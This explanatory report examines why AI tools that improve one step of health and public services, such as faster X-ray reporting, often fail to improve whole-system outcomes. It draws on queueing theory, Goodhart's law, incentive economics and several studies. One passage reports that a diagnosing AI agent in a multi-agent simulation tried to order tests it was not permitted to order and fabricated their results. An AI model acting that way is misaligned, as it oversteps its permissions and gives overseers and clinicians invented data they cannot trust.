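# Local measures of AI tools and whole-system results in health and public services

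## Local measures and whole-system goals

Most AI tools in health care and public administration do one step of a longer service. A program reads X-rays, drafts consultation notes or sorts benefit applications, and people do the rest. Hospitals, agencies and researchers usually judge such a tool by its effect on that one step, such as minutes saved, abnormalities found or correct predictions. The service exists for some other purpose, such as treating cancer early or paying the right people the right amount, and improving one step does not guarantee that the service will achieve that purpose better.

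Suppose people with a suspicious chest X-ray at one hospital wait 42 days for a diagnosis. The radiologist's report takes two of those days, and the hospital buys software that cuts this to one. If the saved day carried through to the end, people would wait 41 days, a difference few of them would notice. But it may not carry through at all. If everyone next needs a CT scan, a more detailed, cross-sectional X-ray image, and the scanner has no free slots, they all join its queue a day sooner, in the same order as before. The scanner still handles the same number of people per day, so each scan and diagnosis happens on the same date as it would have without the software.

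Reporting time in this example is a *local measure*, a number that describes the tool's own output or the step of work where people use it. A *system measure* describes what the whole service achieves for the people it serves, and at what total cost. Days from X-ray to diagnosis, deaths from lung cancer and total spending are system measures. What belongs in the total depends on the *system boundary*, which defines the people, organisations and period whose gains and losses count. The software is a success if the boundary is drawn around the radiology department, but if it is drawn around the hospital, the only change is the added expense of the software. Data cannot settle where to draw the boundary, because that is a choice about whose losses matter.

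In medicine, a *surrogate measure* is an early or easily counted result that people use in place of the outcome that matters. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) explains that in clinical trials a surrogate stands in for measuring patients' wellbeing, daily functioning or survival directly, and that researchers need scientific grounds for expecting it to predict a treatment's effect on those outcomes. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of length of life. Reporting time is always a local measure. It also becomes a surrogate when someone treats it as a sign that patients get their diagnosis sooner, and that use needs evidence that shorter reporting times go with earlier diagnosis.

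A *balancing measure* is used to check whether a gain in one place has caused a loss in another. For example, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Model for Improvement*, a guide for hospital teams, says that a team shortening hospital stays should check that readmissions are not rising. THIS Institute's *Measurement for Improvement* (2026), from a Cambridge centre that studies health care improvement, recommends a small family of measures because no single number can show every effect of a change.

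### From a tool's output to its effect on people

An AI tool's output helps only if someone decides and acts differently because of it, and the new action leaves a person better off. A whole-system assessment then also includes the total cost of the change to everyone inside the system boundary and how gains and losses are distributed between groups.

Any step between a tool's output and a whole-system result can fail. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians should begin with the decision, and that a tool is not ready for use if no one can explain what should happen differently when its output appears. They also describe outputs that arrive too late to help, or that warn of risks that staff can do nothing about.

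Their example of unfairness starts earlier, with what developers trained a model to predict. US health systems used an algorithm to select patients for extra help managing their care. Its developers trained it to predict future health costs as a proxy for future health needs. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm systematically passed over Black patients with high needs. Comparing the patients it selected with how ill people were in each group would have exposed the problem, but testing how well it predicted costs would not.

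Medical imaging has had a version of this chain since 1991, when *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury) arranged the evidence for an imaging technology in six levels, from image quality to the costs and benefits for society. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) adapted the levels to AI and applied each one to a hypothetical stroke tool that looks for blocked large arteries in CT scans of the brain.

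| Level | What a study of the stroke tool would measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Whether the software processes the scans reliably and gives consistent results |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The share of blocked arteries it finds (sensitivity) and the share of clear scans it correctly passes (specificity) |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether radiologists reach a different, surer or faster diagnosis with it than without it |
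| 4. Treatment | Whether more patients have the clot removed |
| 5. Patient outcome | Long-term brain damage, quality of life, survival |
| 6. Society | Added cost for each added year of life, weighted by the quality of health in that year |

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary for success higher up, but not sufficient. Imaging researchers nevertheless commonly use accuracy as a proxy for patient outcomes, assuming that accurate diagnosis will lead to effective treatment. That assumption is often invalid, according to the review *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*. The claim that each lower level is necessary also fits some AI tools badly. An imaging test helps by giving doctors information, so it has to change someone's thinking before it can change anything else. Software that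 only saves labour could bring benefits at level 6 without improving anything at levels 3 to 5, provided it does no harm at those levels. Boverhof and colleagues allow for such tools with a form of economic analysis that compares only costs. They also add a seventh level, which covers whether results from elsewhere hold in a particular hospital, with its own patients, equipment and ways of working.

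### What can follow a local gain

When a tool improves its own step but not the service as a whole, people tend to say "the benefits did not materialise". That phrase covers at least three different results.

One is *a local gain that brings no system gain*, as in the invented hospital. A close real example is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial across five NHS trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals in England), in which AI moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* (2026). The median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the AI and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In such cases, patients fare about the same as they would have without the tool, and the service has still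 paid for it. Faster reports may start to help patients if the hospital later adds scanning capacity.

Another is *a local gain that moves cost or work elsewhere*. Ercole (2026), in *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, notes that a language model can spare a clinician the search through a patient's records but create new work for whoever has to check its summaries. Work can also pass from frontline staff to supervisors, or from routine cases to the handling of exceptions, and an evaluator who looks only at the original task will often miss it. Ercole expects this displacement but did not observe it in a hospital; the study scored written descriptions of health care jobs for the coordination they demand. Writing from a clinical perspective, Abdelqader and colleagues also describe work passing unacknowledged from physicians to nurses, pharmacists and care managers. Because clinicians'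 time is scarce, Ercole thinks it can be rational to take work off them even if the total stays the same. Evaluators need to count hours and costs on both sides to tell whether the move is worthwhile.

In the worst case, a local gain makes the whole system worse, an example of what systems theorists call *suboptimisation*. Suppose the scanner in the invented hospital handles 100 people a week, exactly as many as radiologists refer. A new tool finds more shadows on X-rays, most of them harmless, and referrals rise to 110. The queue now grows by ten people a week. After ten weeks it is 100 people longer, and everyone in it waits an extra week, including those with cancer, even though the detection rate has gone up. If enough of the extra ten had early cancers, the longer wait might still be worth it, so the detection rate alone cannot show whether patients are better off overall. There are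 hints of this kind of harm in real deployments. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reviews studies that discuss patient outcomes including longer stays in the emergency department and higher detection rates that may lead to unnecessary treatment.

These results are not sharply distinct. A tool that moves work elsewhere makes the whole system worse once that work outweighs the work it saves, and which description fits can depend on where the system's boundary lies. The distinction still matters because the results call for different responses. A manager whose faster reports get stuck in a queue should look at the queue, but if the tool is filling the queue with healthy people, extending it to more clinics would do more damage.

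### Why local measures prevail

Local measures are quick and cheap to collect. The invented hospital could read its new reporting time from its computer system within weeks, while an effect on lung cancer deaths would take years to show. Boverhof and colleagues make the same point about study designs. An accuracy study needs only one contact with patients and no follow-up, whereas running a randomised trial of every radiology tool would take a lot of time and money. Trial designers use surrogates for similar reasons. Manyara and colleagues explain that a surrogate makes a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper, and cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that short, small trials are also poor at detecting harms.

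A tool's effect is easier to identify in local measures than in whole-system results. If reports speed up in the week the software arrives, the software is the obvious explanation, but if lung cancer deaths fall over five years, too many other things will have changed for anyone to be sure of the cause. THIS Institute lists this problem among the drawbacks of outcome measures, along with the difficulty of adjusting for how ill the patients were to begin with. It also says that process measures, which describe the steps of care, have the advantage that they can reveal a problem before patients come to harm. A team that wants to know next month whether its software works therefore needs local measures, but it is a mistake to collect nothing else.

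Budgets are also divided. A radiology department pays for its software and sees its own reporting times, but the costs of the scanner's queue, the family doctor's extra phone calls and treating a cancer found late may all fall on other budgets. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), which presents a World Economic Forum white paper, notes that the people who choose the tools do not bear the consequences.

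Published research also concentrates on local measures. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 173 AI products on sale in Europe and found none for 34% of the products. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review from 2020, 57% tested diagnostic accuracy and about 24% tested anything at level 3 or higher, nearly the same share as in the earlier review. Their search ended in March 2023, and they note that large trials in breast screening have appeared since.

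Newer reviews suggest that studies still favour local measures over whole-system results. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 13 reported process results such as time to diagnosis and none measured patients' health, although several had enrolled thousands of patients in working clinics and could have followed them up. In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, 28 studies examined effects on workflow, five examined clinical outcomes and three examined costs or the wider system. Randomised trials show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 of them, 40 with a favourable main result, but still finds too little evidence to judge cost-effectiveness.

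### NHS England's productivity measure

Even a figure for a whole hospital can fail to measure the whole system. The government requires the health service in England to raise productivity by 2% a year. NHS England, which oversees the service, estimates each trust's progress monthly. It adds up the trust's activity (operations, appointments, emergency visits), weighting each item by its national average cost, and compares the growth in that total with the growth in spending after inflation. If activity rises by 10% and spending after inflation rises by 5%, productivity rises by 4.8% (1.10 / 1.05 ≈ 1.048).

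NHS England acknowledges that this measure omits the quality of care. A hip replacement counts the same however much it improves the patient's life, and an ambulance call-out counts the same however long the ambulance took. Patients value a completed course of care, from the family doctor to the last follow-up, but NHS England counts each part separately because whole courses are hard to measure and because it can credit each part to a particular provider. The Office for National Statistics adjusts its annual figure for quality. Before the pandemic, the adjustment typically added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth; in the latest estimate, for 2022/23, it subtracted 0.2 points. These amounts are not trivial against a 2% target, but the annual figure arrives two to three years late, so it can't help anyone managing a hospital this year.

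The other large omission is effects that cross from one part of the service to another. O’Mahony (2026), NHS England's finance chief, acknowledges in *Productivity plan*, a paper for its board, that the measure does not yet capture these effects, and that technology which removes the need for care can make measured productivity look flat or even falling. For example, if better monitoring at home cuts a hospital's activity by 2% but its spending, mostly on staff and buildings, falls by only 1%, measured productivity drops by about 1% even though fewer people needed a hospital bed. A tool that generated useless extra appointments would raise the figure, as long as spending grew more slowly than the appointments. A productivity target would create a temptation to add such appointments. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to hit it.

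NHS England has fixed part of this problem. It now gives a routine knee replacement the same weight whether it is done as an overnight stay or a cheaper day case, so switching to day cases no longer looks like a fall in output. When a specialist's written advice to a family doctor spares someone a hospital appointment, the advice counts as much as a first appointment. Both fixes work only when there is still some activity to count. If a community nursing team keeps an older person well at home, the figures include the nurses' visits but not the ambulance journey and hospital stay they prevented.

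## Why improving one step can leave the whole service worse

In the early 1950s, specialists in operations research, the use of scientific methods to help organisations choose between courses of action, were taking techniques from military planning into government offices and factories. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warned that they usually adopted the first plausible measure of success they thought of, and that an exact calculation with the wrong measure answers the wrong question. McKean (1953), a colleague of Hitch's at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, explained in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* why wrong measures are hard to avoid. The leaders of a large organisation cannot make every decision, so each department chooses between its own options by its own test. McKean called this sub-optimisation and did not mean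 it as a criticism, since large organisations have no other way to work. Later writers mostly use the word for cases where it does harm.

A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling costs can reduce the firm's profits, and so can a foreman who minimises rejected parts. A firm can check its departments against its profits, but a government office has no such figure and may judge itself by letters written per typist. McKean thought nobody could prove as a general rule that partial improvements lead towards the overall goal, and suspected that some do worse than tossing a coin.

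Research in economics, psychology and management suggests five mechanisms by which improving one step can leave the whole service no better or make it worse. Each depends on particular conditions, and several can occur in the same service at once.

### A bottleneck elsewhere

In the invented hospital, the CT scanner was the *bottleneck*, the step with the least spare capacity, which limits how many cases the whole service can complete. Suppose that at another hospital radiologists can report on 20 patients a day, but the clinic that sees those patients next has room for only 10. The clinic is then the bottleneck, and faster reporting would not let the service complete more than 10 cases a day.

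Eliyahu Goldratt turned this observation into a management method called the theory of constraints, which Aceso Health's *Can the Theory of Constraints aid in managing our healthcare bottlenecks?* traces to his 1984 book *The Goal*. *Applying the theory of constraints in health care* (2002) defines a constraint as "anything that limits a system from achieving higher performance versus its goal", and assumes that every system has at least one and at most a few. A corollary, which goes against many managers' instincts, is that only one part of a system can be busy all the time, and that a system whose parts are all working as hard as they can is performing worse than it could (Wilkens, *What is Critical Chain Project Management and How Can it Be Useful*, 2018).

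The arithmetic of queues explains why idle time is useful. Suppose the clinic can see 10 patients a day on average, and that both the arrivals and the length of appointments vary at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the mean time from joining it to leaving the clinic, in days, is

1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

At 8 arrivals a day, the mean time is half a day. At 9.5 it is two days, so a 19% rise in referrals has quadrupled the time, although the clinic still has enough capacity, on average, to see everyone. At 9.9 the mean is ten days, and at 10 the queue grows without limit. With 8 arrivals a day, the clinic has a fifth of its time free, which staff use to catch up after busy spells. With 9.5 it has only a twentieth, and staff can't save unused time from a quiet morning for a crowded afternoon.

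Delays in real clinics should climb less steeply than this, because appointments smooth out arrivals and some patients give up when the wait gets long. The general shape is still a good guide. Extra patients add little delay when a clinic has plenty of spare capacity, but a lot when it is nearly full.

By the same formula, a tool's benefit depends heavily on which step it speeds up. At 9.5 patients a day, the radiologists, who have capacity for 20, account for about 0.1 of the 2.1 days each patient's journey takes. Software that doubles their capacity shortens the journey by about 3%, whereas raising the clinic's capacity by a tenth, from 10 patients a day to 11, shortens it by nearly two thirds.

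A detection tool did harm at the invented hospital by sending the scanner more people than it could handle. At the clinic, the harm would start before the clinic reached capacity. A tool that raised referrals from 8 a day to 9.5 would quadruple the time everyone spends there.

Goldratt's method ends with adding capacity at the constraint and, once the constraint has moved, starting again. Wilkens also writes that in mass production a part commonly waits more than 100 times as long as a machine spends working on it. If a health service had that ratio, a tool that halved the working time at every step would cut the total time by about half a percent, unless it also shortened the queues. Faster reports in the LungIMPACT trial did not lead to clearly earlier diagnoses, and a delay after the report is one possible reason.

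### Work or cost passed to others

McKean's example is a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to reach customers within 48 hours and counts only its own costs. If it buys trucks, other departments may have to send their goods in part-full railway wagons at a higher price. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and adds to its neighbours' laundry bills, and possibly their doctors' bills. The trucks may also bring gains that the department doesn't count, such as advertising on their sides.

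Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to optimisation by computer, where designers choose a quantity for the program to maximise or minimise. Anything they leave out of that quantity is not counted, however much it matters to someone. In the paper's example, a company gives its employees time slots at the water cooler. They wait less but lose the conversations they used to have there, and over time they may become less willing to work together.

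Improving one step makes the whole service worse only when the loss outside the step exceeds the gain inside it. Suppose a drafting tool saves a hospital doctor five minutes per discharge letter, but the letters are longer, and the patient's family doctor and pharmacist each need three extra minutes to read one. The hospital records a saving of five minutes per letter, but the service as a whole loses one. The tool is still worth having, though, if the hospital doctor's time is twice as valuable as the readers'.

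Lau, Boesen and colleagues (2024), in *Siloed mentality, health system suboptimization and the healthcare symphony*, argue that improving parts of the system at the expense of the whole is a fundamental problem in Canadian health care. Family doctors, specialist clinics, hospitals and private providers have separate sources of funding and separate measures of success. A hospital unit may count hours of labour per patient, while the hospital counts procedures and waiting times, and governments look at health spending as a share of the economy. Lau and colleagues think that more productive units often don't add up to a more productive system, although people commonly assume they do. For example, a patient with several chronic illnesses may see a different specialist for each, all following the guideline for their own disease. The patient has to coordinate them, and may experience duplicated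 services and errors in treatment.

A local measure can also show a loss when the system as a whole gains. Treating a stroke in its first hours costs more at the start and saves much more later, but the savings fall in other budgets, which the hospital cannot draw on to cover its higher costs. A hospital that judged the treatment by its own accounts could reject it, even though it makes the whole system cheaper and patients healthier.

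Lau and colleagues support the wider claim with national figures. Canada spent about 12.1% of its GDP on health care in 2023, above the 2021 average of 9.7% for the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the Commonwealth Fund, an American foundation, ranked Canada's health system tenth out of eleven. Suboptimisation would produce this combination of high spending and poor results, but staff shortages and an ageing population, which Lau and colleagues also discuss, could produce it too. None of these figures measures a case in which one unit's gain made the system worse. Lau and colleagues also report that Canadian hospitals have been running at 100% to 120% of capacity, which leaves no room for the extra work a faster unit sends on.

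Economists' standard remedy is to make decision-makers pay for the costs they impose. McKean describes how the US Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of handing them out. He expected people who bought their clothes from an allowance to look after them. But he thought that if they also had to buy rifles and hand grenades from that allowance, they might make choices that served the Defense Department poorly. A hospital could face the same problem if it charged its radiology department for every CT scan that the department's software prompts. The charge would make the cost visible, but it would also give radiologists a reason not to report a shadow they were unsure about.

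### A measure that parts from the goal under pressure

In the 1970s central banks tried to manage their economies by controlling the amount of money in circulation, relying on past statistical links between money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England used such a link to argue for lifting limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and the amount of money grew far faster than the link predicted.

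Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, later recalled that some weakening of statistical patterns was to be expected in years of oil shocks and high inflation. He found it remarkable, in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, but economists and managers now quote it as Goodhart's law.

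This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a hospital notices that patients with same-day X-ray reports start treatment sooner. This is because radiologists report the most worrying X-rays first and phone the specialist about them. If the hospital then buys software that gives every patient a same-day report, the link between fast reports and early treatment disappears, because the phone calls were speeding up treatment and nobody is making more of them.

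Campbell (2011, first published in 1976) proposed that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In an employment office that rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. Staff rated by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

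Some police departments had to show a high clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints until they had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell cites believed that these included burglaries somebody else had committed. In Texarkana, USA, private contractors tutored struggling pupils and were paid based on the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

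Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal, and almost all of it is about failures. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost their value when they became the goal of teaching. Similarly, a hospital might use reporting times to spot problems for years, then make them an unreliable measure within a few months by tying a bonus to them.

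Even a conscientious employee responds to such a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the economics of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each one, a list of numbers they call *t*. The employer chooses rates of pay for the measured results, α. The combined value to both sides is

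B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here B is the benefit of the work to the employer and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of risk, which arises because pay based on measured results varies with luck as well as effort. This cost is higher when the measures are noisier (Σ) or the worker dislikes risk more (r). The employer wants to maximize this total, but the worker will respond to the pay rates by choosing whatever *t* suits them best.

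If how hard a job feels to a worker depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one task leads the worker to give less attention to the others. Suppose a radiologist divides eight hours between writing reports and discussing difficult cases with other doctors, and the value of the day is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. Four hours of each gives a value of 16. A bonus per report might shift the split to seven hours of reports and one of discussion. The hospital would record 75% more reporting, but the value of the day would fall to 7.

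Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when part of the job can be measured well, provided that workers do a reasonable amount without a bonus. They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An AI tool that times every report to the second makes reporting easier to reward but leaves discussions as hard to count as before. If the software did most of the countable work, however, the hospital could pay its radiologists a fixed wage for the part that needs judgement.

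### Incentives that stay the same

A new tool often leaves the incentives of the people around it unchanged. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes organisations that reward the behaviour they want to discourage. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its payments for surgery by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients who were underpaid complained, but many who were overpaid did not, and new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A program that helped those staff process claims faster would also have sped up the overpayments.

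Kerr's medical example is more relevant to AI that detects disease. Doctors risk guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit if they tell a sick person they are well, but much less if they diagnose an illness that isn't there, and they may earn more from the further visits. Kerr concludes that patients and fellow doctors in effect reward overdiagnosis while hoping that doctors will avoid it. Software that points out more possible abnormalities doesn't change these incentives, and it gives a cautious doctor more findings to act on.

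Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, models the general problem as a small game in which each hospital ward decides whether to reveal its free beds to the rest of the hospital or hide them. Revealing a bed helps other patients move through the hospital but soon brings the ward a new patient. Hiding it limits the ward's workload and protects its margin of safety, but can add to congestion elsewhere. A ward's payoff is its benefit from better patient flow minus the burden of its own work and risk. Ercole assumes that revealing beds burdens a ward more than hiding them, and that a ward gains almost nothing if it is the only one to reveal.

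Ercole states the game in inequalities, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a ward loses 5 by revealing and 2 by hiding. Its benefit is 6 if all the wards reveal, 5 if every ward but itself reveals, 1 if it alone reveals, and 0 if none do.

| Situation | The other wards | Payoff if this ward reveals | Payoff if it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | all hide | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
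| Original costs | all reveal | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| AI cuts both costs by 1 | all hide | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| AI cuts both costs by 1 | all reveal | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Cost of revealing capped at 2 | all hide | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Cost of revealing capped at 2 | all reveal | 6 − 2 = 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

With the original costs, each ward does better by 2 if it hides than if it reveals, whatever the others do. So they all hide and each ends up with −2, although each would have 1 if they all revealed. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because no ward can do better by changing only its own choice.

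Ercole distinguishes three kinds of AI by their effect on this game. *Effort-reducing AI* reduces the effort a task takes. Examples include software that writes up consultations, drafts discharge summaries and referral letters, or sorts a clinician's inbox. If it reduces the effort of both choices by 1, every ward is better off by 1, and staff may well be glad of the tool. But hiding is still better by 2, and no more beds become available.

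*Observability-oriented AI* makes the state of the hospital easier to see, for example by forecasting when patients will go home or drawing attention to delays. It changes what wards do only if they are penalised for hiding beds. With these numbers, the expected penalty for hiding a bed has to be more than 2. If managers notice and act on half of the hidden beds, the penalty for each of those beds has to be more than 4. Ercole adds that wards may learn to make their free beds harder to detect, which would weaken the effect.

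*Mechanism-level AI* changes the consequences of a ward's choice. The hospital could, for instance, promise extra staff to any ward that reveals a bed early and commit them before the new patient arrives, or a central team could take over the work that follows. If this limits the burden of revealing to 2, a ward does better by 1 when it reveals than when it hides, whatever the other wards do. Every ward then reveals and has a payoff of 4. The hospital takes on the other 3 per ward, so the overall payoff is 1 per ward, still better than the original −2.

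Ercole says this third kind is not yet prevalent in health care, and that its defining feature is institutional, not technical. A promise of extra staff does not need AI, although software might make it easier to keep. The boundaries between the kinds are also not sharp. A tool that cut only the cost of revealing, by more than 2, would change the wards' behaviour just as well as the cap, and Ercole's inequality allows for this. It is more useful to ask whether a tool closes the gap between the two choices than to ask which kind it is. Software that makes all paperwork easier probably will not close that gap.

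The result also depends on what a ward gains by hiding when the others reveal. If that benefit were 2 instead of 5, a ward would get 0 from hiding and 1 from revealing, so once everyone had started to reveal, nobody would want to stop. A temporary push, such as a month of close attention from managers, could then be enough. Ercole calls the analysis deliberately minimal and notes that real wards make this choice repeatedly and learn from it. Wards that deal with each other every day may start to return favours, which a game played once leaves out. Ercole expects habits that protect a ward from open-ended risk to spread instead, but did not observe any wards.

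A hidden bed is not always a failure. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewards which look inconsistent can be a sensible way to do it. A hospital wants its patients to move quickly, but it also wants nurses to have time for the ones already on the ward. Anyone designing a system to reveal free beds needs to know how many were hidden to protect patients or staff.

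### Demand that rises when a step gets cheaper

When a tool makes a step quicker or cheaper, people may carry out that step more often. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth burning coal in more places. Total spending can rise in the same way. If the cost of a consultation falls by 20%, from £50 to £40, total spending stays at £50,000 if the number of consultations rises by 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250, and goes up if the number rises by more than that.

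Spending elsewhere may rise well before that point. If one consultation in five leads to a £200 scan, and the extra patients need scans as often as the others, spending on scans rises from £40,000 to £50,000. A manager who looks only at consultations sees a lower cost for each one and no change in their total cost, but the health service is paying £10,000 more.

Waiting times can rise again in the same way. The clinic with 9.5 arrivals a day has a mean time of two days. If an AI tool raises its capacity from 10 patients a day to 11, the mean falls to 0.67 days. Family doctors who notice the shorter wait could then start to refer people they would previously have monitored themselves. If this raises arrivals to 10.5 a day by the end of the year, the mean returns to two days. An evaluation that measured the wait only in the first month would miss this increase.

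However, the clinic now sees one more patient a day, which may be what the service needed. If the new patients had been going without care, the tool has done a lot of good even though the queue looks the same. If most of them would have got better without an appointment, the extra capacity has achieved very little. Waiting time and the number of patients seen would be the same in both cases.

How much demand rises depends on what was limiting it. A tool that reads X-rays faster may bring in few new patients if doctors were already ordering every X-ray they thought useful. Demand should rise more when people had been put off by the effort of asking. Writing a complaint or an application used to take an evening, and AI has reduced that to minutes, so public bodies can receive large numbers of AI-written requests. The sender saves time, but the extra work falls on an office that may not have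 bought any AI.

### When local gains add up

By the same reasoning, a local gain should reach the whole service when the step affects nothing else. For example, software that cuts a scanner's electricity bill without changing the scans saves the health service exactly what it saves the radiology department. In less simple cases, McKean advised departments to use the test that top executives would apply if they had to examine the problem themselves.

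A tool that relieves the bottleneck should help a great deal, as the extra tenth of capacity at the clinic did, provided the next step can take the additional patients. Time savings also depend on spare capacity. A tool that saves a doctor five minutes in each of twelve appointments frees an hour, but the clinic can see more patients only if it combines those minutes into new appointments and has a room and a nurse for them. The doctor may instead go home on time, which is worth something but does not shorten patients' waits.

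A measure is also safer to rely on when what it measures causes the outcome rather than just correlating with it. Time to treatment after a stroke is a good example, because brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked. Even then, a hospital under pressure could improve its figures by recording a later start time.

These conditions do not show how often each case occurs. Kerr and Campbell collected examples that made their point, without counting the organisations in which an ordinary target worked. Ercole's game would come out differently with other payoffs, and nobody knows the payoffs of real wards. With five mechanisms to choose from, it is too easy to find one that fits a disappointing result afterwards. The mechanisms are more useful for making predictions before a tool arrives, because each implies a different change. If the trouble is a bottleneck, then with patient numbers unchanged,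 waits will be shorter at the improved step and longer at the next one. If the tool is passing work on, other staff will spend more hours on each patient. If demand is rising, more patients will come.

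## Accuracy scores compared with end results

Many studies of AI tools measure only accuracy. To find out whether accuracy leads to better results, researchers have to measure both in the same system.

### A team of the best components

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) did this with teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The study used the records of 2,400 people who had gone to one American hospital's emergency department with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis or an inflammation of the gallbladder, pancreas or bowel, and the agents had to identify which condition each person had.

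Each team split the work among three agents. The first requested physical exams, lab tests and scans, and a separate program looked up the results in the patient's record. The second labelled each lab value as high, normal or low. The third produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

Bedi and colleagues chose the agents by having eight language models each do the whole job alone on 1,190 of the cases, then taking the best performer at each task. For the first task, they took the share of the kinds of test recommended in medical guidelines that a model had ordered, and divided it by the number of tests it ordered. This favours a model that covers many of the recommended kinds with few tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came first. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was best at labelling laboratory values, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at diagnosis. They called this team "Best of Breed" and compared it with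 25 other teams, and with the eight models working alone, on another 1,190 cases.

| | Best of Breed | Most accurate team | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values labelled correctly | 85.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Recommended kinds of test covered | 46% | 71% | 67% |
| Cost of laboratory tests per patient | $14 | $50 | $63 |
| Correct diagnosis | 67.7% | 77.4% | 75.6% |

Best of Breed was better at labelling and much cheaper, but only two of the other 25 teams diagnosed less accurately. Its diagnosing model scored eight points higher when it worked alone.

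Bedi and colleagues blame the way the agents worked together. The first agent sometimes stopped before asking for an essential scan. The diagnosing agent then tried to order tests itself, which the rules did not allow, and made up the results. It did this in 165 of the 1,190 cases, compared with five for the most accurate team. Bedi and colleagues suspect that some information gets lost when one agent hands over to the next, because models from different developers write and read it differently.

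Their detailed results also fit the simpler explanation that they chose the first agent by a poor measure. The seven teams that used GPT-4o to gather information all diagnosed less accurately (67.4% to 71.9%) than any of the 15 teams that used a Gemini, Claude or Llama model or OpenAI's o3-mini instead (72.4% to 77.4%). One of the seven used GPT-4o for all three tasks, so a mixture of developers cannot explain its low score. In the Best of Breed team, GPT-4o covered 46% of the recommended kinds of test, below the 50% minimum that Bedi and colleagues had set when they chose it. Across all systems, the measure they used to choose it had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis (−0.06).

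The pairing of models also mattered, which tests of each component alone could not have shown. When GPT-4o gathered the information, teams with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the diagnosing model scored about three to four points lower than teams with other diagnosing models, although Gemini had been the best at diagnosis when it gathered its own information.

The gap of nearly ten points somewhat overstates the winner's advantage, because the highest of 25 scores is usually high partly by luck. But teams that used only one or two different models typically scored about 74%, still well above Best of Breed.

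The study was also a simulation based on old records. The diagnosing agent could not send a case back for another scan, as a doctor would, and every patient had one of four conditions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. A correct diagnosis is itself a surrogate measure. No patient was treated on the basis of these diagnoses, so the study cannot show how much harm the errors would have done.

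### Dropout prediction in Wisconsin

Wisconsin schools used the state's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, for long enough that researchers could see what became of the students. The system gave middle school students a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of finishing high school on time and labelled each as low, moderate or high risk. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test results, family income, race and school size. High school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new students to look at first. The state recommended starting with the high-risk group, about 11% of students, but each school chose what help to offer.

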